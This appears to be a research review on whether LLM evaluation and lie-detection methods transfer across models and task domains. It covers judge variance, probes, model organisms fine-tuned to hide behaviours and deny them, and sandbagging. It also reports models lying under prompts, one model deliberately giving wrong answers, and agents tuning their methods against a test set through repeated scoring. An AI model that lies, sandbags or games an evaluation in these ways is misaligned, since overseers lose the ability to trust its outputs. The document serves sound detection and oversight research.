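When an LLM scores the responses, the choice of judge can matter more than the questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and its interactions with the responses and the prompt wording brought the total to 73%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored against an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Researchers therefore can't assume that the factors that matter most in one kind of evaluation also matter most in another.

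Collecting more data in one configuration can make a confidence interval misleading. Messing simulated an evaluation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, and checked how often 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the average over three judges and five prompts. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 the intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

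*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026) is a tutorial on planning such a study. It simulates ratings of 120 requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three models rate each request for appropriateness five times with each of four wordings of the same marking instructions, for 7,200 ratings in total.

| Source of variation in the simulated ratings | Share of variance |
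|---|---|
| Consistent differences between requests | 67.5% |
| Models disagree about which requests are better | 9.5% |
| Run-to-run variation and unexplained error | 6.7% |
| Some models give higher marks overall | 4.8% |
| Three-way interaction of request, model and wording | 4.5% |
| Some wordings lead to higher marks overall | 3.3% |
| Wordings change which requests come out better | 3.2% |
| Effect of wording on marks differs by model | 0.5% |

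Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed closely, with a median of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many studies stop at this check. But when the choice of model and wording counts as a source of error, a single rating has a generalizability coefficient of only 0.74. This coefficient divides the variance from consistent differences between requests by the sum of that variance and the variance of errors that could change the requests' ranking.

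Averaging five runs raises the coefficient only to 0.78. Four ratings from two models with two wordings each reach 0.88, compared with 0.84 for one model with four wordings. To reach the 0.93 that the repeated runs appeared to show, Kishore needs about three wordings and three models, with one run of each combination. Kishore chose the variances that generated these ratings, so the shares illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models. Different variances would change the recommended numbers.

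Kishore and Messing differ on whether to treat the rating models as fixed or random. Messing treats them as fixed because researchers usually pick them deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. Kishore would treat them as random if the claim is about capable language models in general. In the tutorial's full design, with four wordings and three models, fixing the models raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to the judgements of those three models.

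Kishore also built in a bias towards longer requests. Because all three models shared it, the variance analysis counted it as a consistent difference between requests, which made the ratings look more dependable. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the ratings with simulated human ones. A large crossed study can therefore show that a result holds across many evaluators without showing that the evaluators are right.

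### Crossed and leave-one-domain-out designs

Crossed designs grow quickly because every new domain needs a result for every combination of model and evaluator. *DEPART* combined seven models with about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. Full crossing may also be impossible if, for example, debates about medicine need a doctor as judge and debates about law need a lawyer.

The alternative is to give each domain its own judges, which statisticians call nesting. In the invented example, three domains with two judges each would need six judges instead of two. The number of results would still be 24, but the standard error would fall from 6.3 to 5.8 because the average would cover more judges. However, if debate did badly in law, the researchers couldn't tell whether the domain or its two judges were responsible.

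Neither design shows how a trained method will do in a new domain if the researchers trained it on every domain in the study. In a leave-one-domain-out design, they train it on all the domains but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat until each domain has been left out once. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with classifiers that detect malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. For comparison, it also tries leaving out a whole category of attack, which is a coarser division.

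*Latent Undertow* (2026) uses the same design to test five types of probe on 29 datasets. It keeps the decision threshold at 0.5, because resetting it for each dataset would also test how well someone can calibrate the probe. All five types failed almost completely on some of the left-out datasets, with accuracy below 3% on one. The paper attributes this to a shift in the scale of the scores, so some of these probes may have carried a useful signal despite a misplaced threshold.

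The 29 tests are not independent, since any two of the training sets have 27 datasets in common. They also cover only the kinds of domain that the researchers thought to collect. A leave-one-domain-out average predicts performance on a new domain better than a test on familiar domains does, but it is weak evidence about performance on a domain unlike any of the 29.

Leaving cases out can also help check a variance estimate. When Messing dropped each of the three safety judges in turn, the share of variance involving the judges stayed between 68% and 83%, so the result did not depend on any single judge.

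### Few cases and no population to sample

A small study gives poor estimates of the variances these calculations need. If researchers estimate a standard deviation of 8 points from three domains, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 50, even if they measured the gain in each domain perfectly. Kishore's simulation has the same problem, with an estimated variance of 0.077 between the three models' average marks and an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

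Rules of thumb for the minimum number of cases differ widely. In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) call the threshold arbitrary and report that ecologists ask for at least five and sometimes eight, psychologists for 10 to 20, and sociologists for 30 to 50. The study in the invented example has too few models, domains and judges to meet even the ecologists' minimum. With fewer than five cases, the estimated variance may also come out as zero, and the domains will then appear not to differ.

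Researchers can at least account for this uncertainty in their conclusions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates its generalizability coefficients from the whole range of plausible variances instead of a single best estimate. Prompt wordings are easier to add than models or expert judges, and Kishore suggests using six to ten that experts have checked for equivalence.

The models in a study are also rarely a random sample. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two human raters with seven AI raters on 120 essays in Chinese. They treated the raters as representative of a larger universe of raters, but they had picked the seven models, all of which came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong,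 they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agree more, so testing only the best current models increases the overlap in errors.

Correlation between cases reduces the effective size of a sample. If *k* cases have an average correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLM judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If the four model effects in the invented example also had an average correlation of 0.39, they would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent models, and the standard error would rise from 6.3 to about 7.1. At that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones.

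One partial remedy is to include model family as a separate factor, as *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) does when analyzing how mathematical ability transfers between languages. The number of families then limits the precision of a general claim, and a study of 20 models from three developers has only three families.

A claim about future models is harder to support, because nobody can sample models that don't exist yet. Higgins and colleagues accept that the population behind a random-effects analysis is imaginary. They rely instead on exchangeability, the judgement that effects may differ but nobody can say in advance which will be larger. That judgement is plausible for two models of similar size and age, but much less so for a current model and its successor, because the successor will probably be more capable and the gain from a method may depend on capability, as it does for lie detectors.

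When a known characteristic affects the results, Higgins and colleagues suggest including it in the analysis and assuming exchangeability only for the differences that remain. Researchers could estimate how the gain from debate changes with a model's general ability and use that trend to predict the gain for a stronger model. The prediction would depend on the trend continuing beyond the most capable model tested.

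## Transfer across models

A verification method transfers across models if it still works when a different model produces the outputs or internal states it checks. A test of this should use the same kind of task and source of labels for each model, whether the method is frozen or refitted, so that any change in the result comes from the model.

Model families differ in developer, architecture and training data. Individual models also differ in size (the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts), capability and training history, such as whether someone has fine-tuned them to keep a secret. If a detector works on a large Llama model and fails on a small Qwen model, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparisons are more informative if they hold something fixed, for example by testing several sizes within one family, two releases of the same size, or one model before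 and after fine-tuning. Capability is hard to change on its own, so researchers usually look for a trend across many models.

A model's size is a poor proxy for its capability. Qwen 3.5 4B scores 27 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks, while the much larger but older Llama 3.3 70B scores 14.

Wrong answers can also be harder to detect when a stronger model writes them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check answers written by weaker and stronger models. When the answers came from stronger models, the checkers still accepted most of the correct ones but rejected far fewer of the wrong ones. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, while strong models carried an early mistake consistently through a well-organized solution. A checker tested only on weak models' mistakes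 can therefore seem more reliable than it will be on strong models' mistakes.

### How four lie detectors work

To train an activation probe, researchers give a model simple factual statements, once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They record the activations and fit a classifier to distinguish the two conditions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the training leaves out the end of each statement. If the model has read only "The blue whale is the", the probe can't learn whether the finished sentence is true, so it has to detect the effect of the instruction.

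The unrelated-questions classifier detects lies from a model's answers to yes/no questions, without access to its activations. After a suspected lie, a tester asks the model a fixed list of questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia or whether lying sometimes feels good, along with some nonsense questions. The tester asks each question in a fresh copy of the conversation so that the answers don't influence one another. A simple classifier then converts the pattern of answers into a probability that the original statement was a lie.

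To use a follow-up-question probe, researchers ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read its activations at the point where it answers yes or no. The answer may also be a lie, so the training examples include conversations in which the model lied and then denied it.

A chain-of-thought judge is an LLM that reads the conversation, including any reasoning the model wrote before replying, and rates how likely it is that the model lied. Its success depends on how much the model writes down.

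### Early results on unfamiliar models

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced the unrelated-questions classifier in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They trained it on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, then applied it to other models without retraining. When those models were prompted to lie, its AUROC was 0.88 on Alpaca 7B and 0.80 on Vicuna 7B. On LLaMA models that they fine-tuned to lie, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 across four versions of LLaMA 30B and from 0.46 to 1.00 across five versions of LLaMA 7B. The five 7B versions differed only in their fine-tuning, yet the classifier's performance on them ranged from perfect to slightly worse than chance.

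Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledged that some of their experiments would have needed a different threshold, and that setting one takes labelled data. They also couldn't explain why the detector worked on other models. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the chance that the model would lie in its next replies, so it may have been detecting a general disposition to keep lying. If so, it could miss a model that lies about a single secret and is otherwise honest, though in a test with GPT-3.5 the AUROC was still 0.98 when the model lied about only one topic.

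In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published tests of an activation probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probe on simple facts, but its AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets where the model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on a test). The later correction to the probe's threshold doesn't affect these figures.

Natarajan and colleagues refitted the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model from another family. On sandbagging, the probe's AUROC was 0.518, close to chance. Gemma generated its own replies, so the lies differed as well as the model. The result shows that the recipe isn't reliable on every model, but not whether family, size or capability was responsible.

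The finding that instructions explain most of the variation in such probes' performance held up better. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma with different instructions, training facts, layers and ways of choosing words. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and for 71.0% when they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. Someone building a probe for a third model therefore has good reason to experiment with the instructions first, but can't infer from these results how accurate the probe will be.

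A trained probe may also transfer between model families without refitting. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, made models with different internal coordinates comparable by using relative representations, which usually describe each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. A probe trained on one family had an average AUROC of 0.933 on two others, or 0.821 when the method of inducing the lie also changed. The study was small and used small models. In a related experiment with the same kind of probe, every lie came from the same role-play template and the honest prompts were plain questions, so Nyoma warns that the probe may have recognized the template.

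### One recipe on four models

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, made wider comparisons possible. According to Al Zami and colleagues, its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B and fine-tuned versions of them. All four are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters. On most of the datasets, activation probes trained on pairs of instructions had near-chance balanced accuracy when their threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. An LLM judge did best overall, but it couldn't detect when a model falsely claimed not to know something.

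Liars' Bench doesn't cover every kind of lie for every model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tested its probes on three kinds of lie from the benchmark, and only Llama had data for all three. Gemma had data for one, and Mistral and Qwen had data for the other two. If a detector scores lower on Gemma than on Qwen, the reason may be the kind of lie rather than the model.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to find out why a detection method worked on three of four models and failed on the other. They rebuilt their detector, a broader version of the role-play detector described earlier, at the middle layer of each model. On Llama, it had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also outperformed the ordinary probes by 0.094 on Mistral and 0.175 on Gemma. On Qwen, it scored 0.453, below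 the ordinary probes' 0.559.

One possible explanation was that Qwen role-played poorly. It stayed fully in character in only 28% of its role-play replies, compared with 68% to 96% for the other models. Al Zami and colleagues rewrote the prompts and raised Qwen's rate to 69%, but the detector still scored only 0.469. Much of the failure came from the dataset of false claims of ignorance. With that dataset left out, the new version scored 0.674 and the ordinary probes scored 0.608.

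The choice of layer also mattered. On Qwen, the original detector stayed near chance through the first 71% of the model's depth, then reached 0.852 at a later layer. Al Zami and colleagues found this layer only by looking at the results, so 0.852 is probably too optimistic. Still, a method that fixes the layer in advance could fail on a model where searching for the best layer on separate validation data would succeed. Researchers who claim that a refitted detector transfers should therefore report how much searching the refitting included.

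Whether a lie detector transfers to another dataset can also depend on the model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained detectors on one set of lies and applied them to another. On Llama models, the detectors worked reasonably well, though they raised more false alarms than a detector trained on the second set. On Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the truthful replies.

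### Thirty-one models that lied when prompted

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a much broader test, comparing all four types of detector on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lying through direct orders, pressure or role play. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

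The two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier were trained separately for each model, with each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, needed no refitting. The study therefore tested whether the three training procedures and the unchanged judge work across models.

The rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy, mentioned earlier, were 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the exceptions were large, as the results for seven of the models show:

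| Model | Capability index | Activation probe | Follow-up probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 46 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
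| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

In the Gemma 4 family, the activation probe improved steadily from the smallest model to the largest, while the follow-up probe did worst on the largest. A researcher who had tested only Gemma 4 would have drawn opposite conclusions about size from the two detectors. The activation probe scored 11 points lower on the same-size successor to Qwen 3.5 27B than on Qwen 3.5 27B itself, even though the newer model is more capable and the researchers had refitted the probe.

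The judge's low score on Llama 3.3 70B probably has more to do with the kind of model than with its capability. The judge reached 0.94 on Gemma 4 E2B, which has almost the same capability score and far fewer parameters. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't write out its reasoning before replying, so the judge had little to assess except the answer. The judge was also close to chance on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Because these older models are near the bottom of the capability index, the judge's apparent improvement with capability may come partly from newer models writing out their reasoning.

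The unrelated-questions classifier needs an immediate yes or no, so the researchers couldn't train it on three models whose reasoning couldn't be switched off. Also, 11 of the 31 models are versions of Qwen, so the results don't come from 31 independent cases.

### Models trained to lie

All 31 models had lied because a prompt led them to. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms (models deliberately given a known flaw) from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. Some invented academic citations, some deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and some assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

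To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the replies. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the original model on the questions and edited replies, so that it would behave the same way without instructions. They asked each organism about its secret and, as controls, about behaviours it didn't have. They refitted the two probes and the classifier to each organism.

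| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. The study's separate results for the two original Qwen models differ somewhat. Prompted balanced accuracies were 0.93 and 0.88 for the follow-up probe and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated-questions classifier. Using these results instead of the medians makes the probe's drop in accuracy on the organisms larger and the classifier's smaller, but both drops are still large.

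The judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the organisms' written reasoning to select the lies.

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, especially for the activation probe, so part of the loss may come from the threshold. A rough calculation shows how much. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold can achieve is

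Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. An AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Resetting the threshold might therefore have recovered about half of the activation probe's loss. The follow-up probe, at 0.65, was already close to this limit. For the unrelated-questions classifier the limit is about 0.59, so most of its signal had gone.

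The organisms differed from the earlier models in both what they lied about and how they had learned to lie. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender secret without fine-tuning it. The activation probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. Fine-tuning can't explain those failures, which suggests that neither detector works on this kind of secret. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 with the prompted secret, so its poor performance on the fine-tuned versions appears to come from the training. This check covered only one of the three groups of organisms.

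The results from Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest that a model's lies can still be detectable after it is trained to lie. Their frozen detector worked on most of the models they had fine-tuned, but those models had learned to answer every question with a lie when playing a particular speaker. The newer model organisms concealed one fact about themselves and were otherwise supposed to behave normally.

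Success across 31 models therefore did not predict the failure on the organisms. The models varied widely in family, size and capability, but not in the source of their lies, so adding another 31 of the same kind wouldn't have helped predict it. The organisms vary in what they hide, but they are limited by coming from two closely related models. Cooney and colleagues also note that lies that emerge by accident in ordinary training might look different from lies a model has learned by imitating its own prompted replies.

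### Whether the labels transfer

A detector can also appear to fail on a new model because the labels for that model are wrong. If a fine-tuned model believes the false statement it was trained to make, or repeats it by reflex, a good lie detector should not flag the statement, even if it is labelled a lie. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For three families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended.

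To check whether the organisms with a gender secret held the intended belief, Cooney and colleagues gave them tasks that the training didn't cover. The user's gender mattered in these tasks but wasn't mentioned, such as when translating a sentence into French, where a verb's form can depend on the speaker's gender. An earlier organism that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time. The new organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Even a model that held the belief firmly wouldn't reach 100%, because some of the tasks have good answers that don't depend on gender.

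Asking the model about itself is less reliable, and its reliability varies by model. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about four of the hidden behaviours, none of which the models had been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B gave false confessions in 17.5% to 20% of cases, while the two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Labels based on a model's own confessions would therefore contain many more errors for Llama than for Qwen, and a comparison of detectors on the two would partly measure that difference in label errors.

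A prompt designed for one model can also elicit a different kind of behavior from another. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset on Gemma 3 27B. According to the prompt, a correct answer will help the user make a biological weapon, and the model should reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Under the dataset's rule, the wrong answer counts as a lie, even though Gemma told the user what it was doing. Smith and colleagues recommend checking a dataset by hand before using it with a new model.

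To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, and a procedure that can show this is already a kind of lie detector. A test set of verified lies therefore contains only lies that at least one method can catch. Cooney and colleagues say it is unclear whether these lies are also easier for other methods to catch. If they are, detectors will look better on verified lies than on lies that nobody knows how to verify.

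Because the 2026 study relied on written reasoning, its results provide little evidence about lies that a model never spells out. Smith and colleagues expect such lies to become a greater concern as models learn to do more without writing down their reasoning. Training a model organism to hide its belief more thoroughly would make the test more realistic but would also remove some of the evidence that it holds the belief.

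### Executable checks that transferred

Checking whether an answer is correct avoids much of this difficulty, because the label doesn't depend on what the model believes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, tested whether checks learned from one model's answers work on another's. They gave a language model examples of right and wrong answers and had it write short Python functions to tell them apart. Over 20 rounds, the system proposed changes based on the functions' mistakes. Each final set contained one to six functions. A language model first extracts the information the functions need from each answer, so the checks are not purely mechanical.

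The training answers came from GPT-4.1. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the finished checks, unchanged, to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the same four benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, programming, calling software functions and following instructions. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. Five language models each wrote checks for all four benchmarks, giving 20 combinations of writer and benchmark. On Gemini's answers, the final checks scored higher than the first drafts in 16 combinations, by up to 54.4 points, the same in three and slightly lower in one.

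The improvement over a first draft can be large even if the final checks have lost accuracy on the new model. It is therefore also worth comparing the final scores on the two models' answers, shown here for two of the writers:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4's checks on GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4's checks on Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 80.1 | 74.8 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
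| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 79.6 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Function calls (ComplexFuncBench) | 85.1 | 49.7 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | 42.6 | 37.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Most scores changed by only a few points, but both sets of checks scored much lower on function calls after the change. GPT-5.4's checks may have stopped distinguishing right from wrong answers there. The published scores fit a version of F1 that averages the results for right and wrong answers. On that version, a program that rejects everything would score 49.7 if about 99% of the answers were wrong, and several other sets of checks scored exactly 49.7 on Gemini's function calls. If that explains their scores, Gemini got so few of these tasks right that the benchmark could hardly test whether the checks recognized a correct answer.

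Executable checks have an advantage over lie detectors because a rule such as "the answer must satisfy every constraint in the question" applies whichever model wrote the answer. But this experiment tested the checks on only one other model, a lightweight one. Many of the learned functions checked format and structure, and a stronger model's wrong answers may be better formatted. The findings in *Variation in Verification* suggest that checks should also be tested on answers from models more capable than the one that produced the training examples.

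### Tests that expire as models improve

Sometimes a method can't be tested on a new model because the test no longer measures the same thing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models trained together. The first describes another model's activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Auditors use the descriptions to look for information that a model has but doesn't include in its output.

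To test this ability, Bazzani and Mossing needed facts that a model had encoded but couldn't report. They chose the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify each of these, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text, so the descriptions revealed information that it couldn't report from the text alone.

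Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate from the text alone. It could report most of what the test treated as hidden, which left little for an autoencoder to reveal. Neither a low gain nor a high accuracy on Opus 4.8 would therefore show whether autoencoders work on capable models. But auditors had already used autoencoders on Opus 4.8 during its training and found cases where it seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply had mentioned.

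Bazzani and Mossing suggest replacing the expired questions with others that the new model can't answer from the text. The new test would measure the same ability with different material, so a change in the score could come from the model or from the questions. If both versions still work on a model of intermediate capability, running them both on it would help separate the two causes.

The other tests also depend on a model's weaknesses. One checks whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, so it requires a model that sometimes follows such hints. Another looks for signs that a model knows it has made something up, so it requires a model that invents a result without saying so when a tool is broken. Either test can be used on a new model as long as the model still makes the relevant mistake often enough.

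Tests of lying can become less useful for newer models, which may not treat the scenarios as real. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the scenarios in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and asked whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. The larger and newer models generally judged most of them implausible. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have made the models more likely to call the scenarios implausible. But if a newer model treats a scenario as fiction, its false statements are weaker evidence of how a detector would handle a real attempt to deceive.

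## Transfer across task domains

A team can also keep the models the same and change the tasks. A task domain is a body of related tasks, such as checking answers to mathematics problems or answering questions about geography. Domains differ in subject, question source, difficulty and answer format. A method can work when one of these changes but fail when several change together.

### Four ways to change the tasks

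Suppose researchers train a classifier to label answers to competition mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. They can then test it on four kinds of new material.

| Change | Example | What the classifier can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same source | Other problems from the same collection | Anything typical of the collection, including its flaws |
| Harder split | The most difficult problems in the collection | The collection's format, style and labelling |
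| New dataset | Problems that another group collected and labelled | Features common to mathematics problems |
| New kind of task | Deciding whether a computer program works | Only what the two tasks have in common |

Testing on new items from the same source is a replication. Each later change removes something the classifier may have been relying on unnoticed, so a pass rules out more explanations for its success. A leave-one-domain-out design can use any of these divisions, and its results are stronger evidence of transfer when the domains differ more.

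The changes don't always get harder in this order, since a difficult split of one collection can be tougher than an easy dataset from elsewhere. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared a change in difficulty with a change in form. With all but one training method, Qwen models trained on small instances of a problem also improved on larger ones. They had more trouble applying what they had learned to a different representation of the same task. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), however, found that training on only easy or only hard examples generalizes poorly to other difficulty levels, although some earlier studies had found easy examples almost as useful as hard ones.

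How researchers choose a harder split also affects the result. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, AI systems that operate software by clicking and typing. Each judge read the record of a run and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human label on 89.7% of 1,019 runs, but on only 69.7% of a hard subset of 284. Every other judge also lost at least 20 points. But the researchers had drawn the subset mostly from runs that their own annotators disagreed about, which made a large drop likely. They had also raised the share of failed runs to 70%, so a judge that rejected every run would have done as well as Claude. A 20-point drop on a split like this is weak evidence of how a judge would do on ordinary difficult work, though the split is still useful for comparing judges.

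Sometimes performance can't be measured directly in the domain that matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses training AI agents on research tasks that people can check and relying on them to generalize to tasks that people can't. The closest available evidence about whether they will generalize comes from transfer between domains where the answers are known.

### Performance gap recovered

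Weak-to-strong supervision is an experimental version of this problem. Researchers train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a more capable model, the strong student, trains on those labels. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for a future AI system more capable than they are. The student can outperform its teacher if the training brings out abilities it already has instead of teaching it to copy the teacher's mistakes.

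The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on the same test set. The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the fully supervised student 80%. If the student trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, its PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A score of 60% would give a PGR of 0, and 55% would give −0.25, meaning the student did worse than its teacher.

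A PGR depends on both ends of the gap. If the researchers in this example had trained the fully supervised student carelessly and it had reached only 76%, the other student would have a PGR of 15/16, or 0.94, with the same accuracy. The size of the gap can also differ between domains. A PGR of 0.94 on a 10-point gap and a PGR of 0.47 on a 20-point gap both represent a gain of 9.4 points, so a lower PGR in a new domain doesn't always mean a smaller improvement in accuracy.

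### Ideas found on chat data, tested on mathematics and code

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies worked in parallel, proposing training methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a mathematical answer is correct, or whether a program is correct. In each case, the trained student is a verification method built from unreliable labels.

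Each domain had one test set resembling the training data and another that was meant to be out of distribution, or different from it:

| Domain | Training data and similar test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

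The code test uses a harder split, while the other two tests use new datasets. Going from chat to mathematics or code changes the kind of task.

The search for better methods used the chat data. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing.

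Wen and colleagues then applied two of the ideas from the chat data to mathematics and code. They could tune each method's numerical settings but not add or remove any part of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its PGR was about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second-best idea had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code.

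Wen and colleagues trace the runner-up's failure to its heavy use of the strong model's predictions from before any training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. This explanation suggests a useful advance check, which is to measure the untrained model's accuracy in the new domain. But the study covers only two ideas and two new domains, so it can't show how often ideas from such a search will transfer.

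Because the methods were tuned, this tested refitted versions of them. Tuning normally requires correct labels, which people might not have when they supervise a system more capable than themselves.

The teacher also had training data from every domain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested a teacher on data unlike its training data. The teacher learned to classify ImageNet images, then labelled ImageNet images altered by 19 types of corruption. For 11 of the 19 types, a student trained on those labels did worse than the teacher, so its PGR was negative. Jeon and colleagues got better results on shifted data by using several teachers and learning which to trust during training. But a method that transfers when a new teacher is trained for each domain could still fail when the only teacher available knows a different domain, as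 would be the case for a human expert working outside their speciality.

### Repeated scoring and shared patterns

The agents that reached the score of 0.97 could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they used the scores to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The winning score therefore partly reflects luck, because the method was chosen for scoring highest. If 100 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.13 too high on average. That is far too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but repeatedly adjusting methods to the same test set can inflate the score further. Limiting submissions helped only when the limits were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds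 of hours of work.

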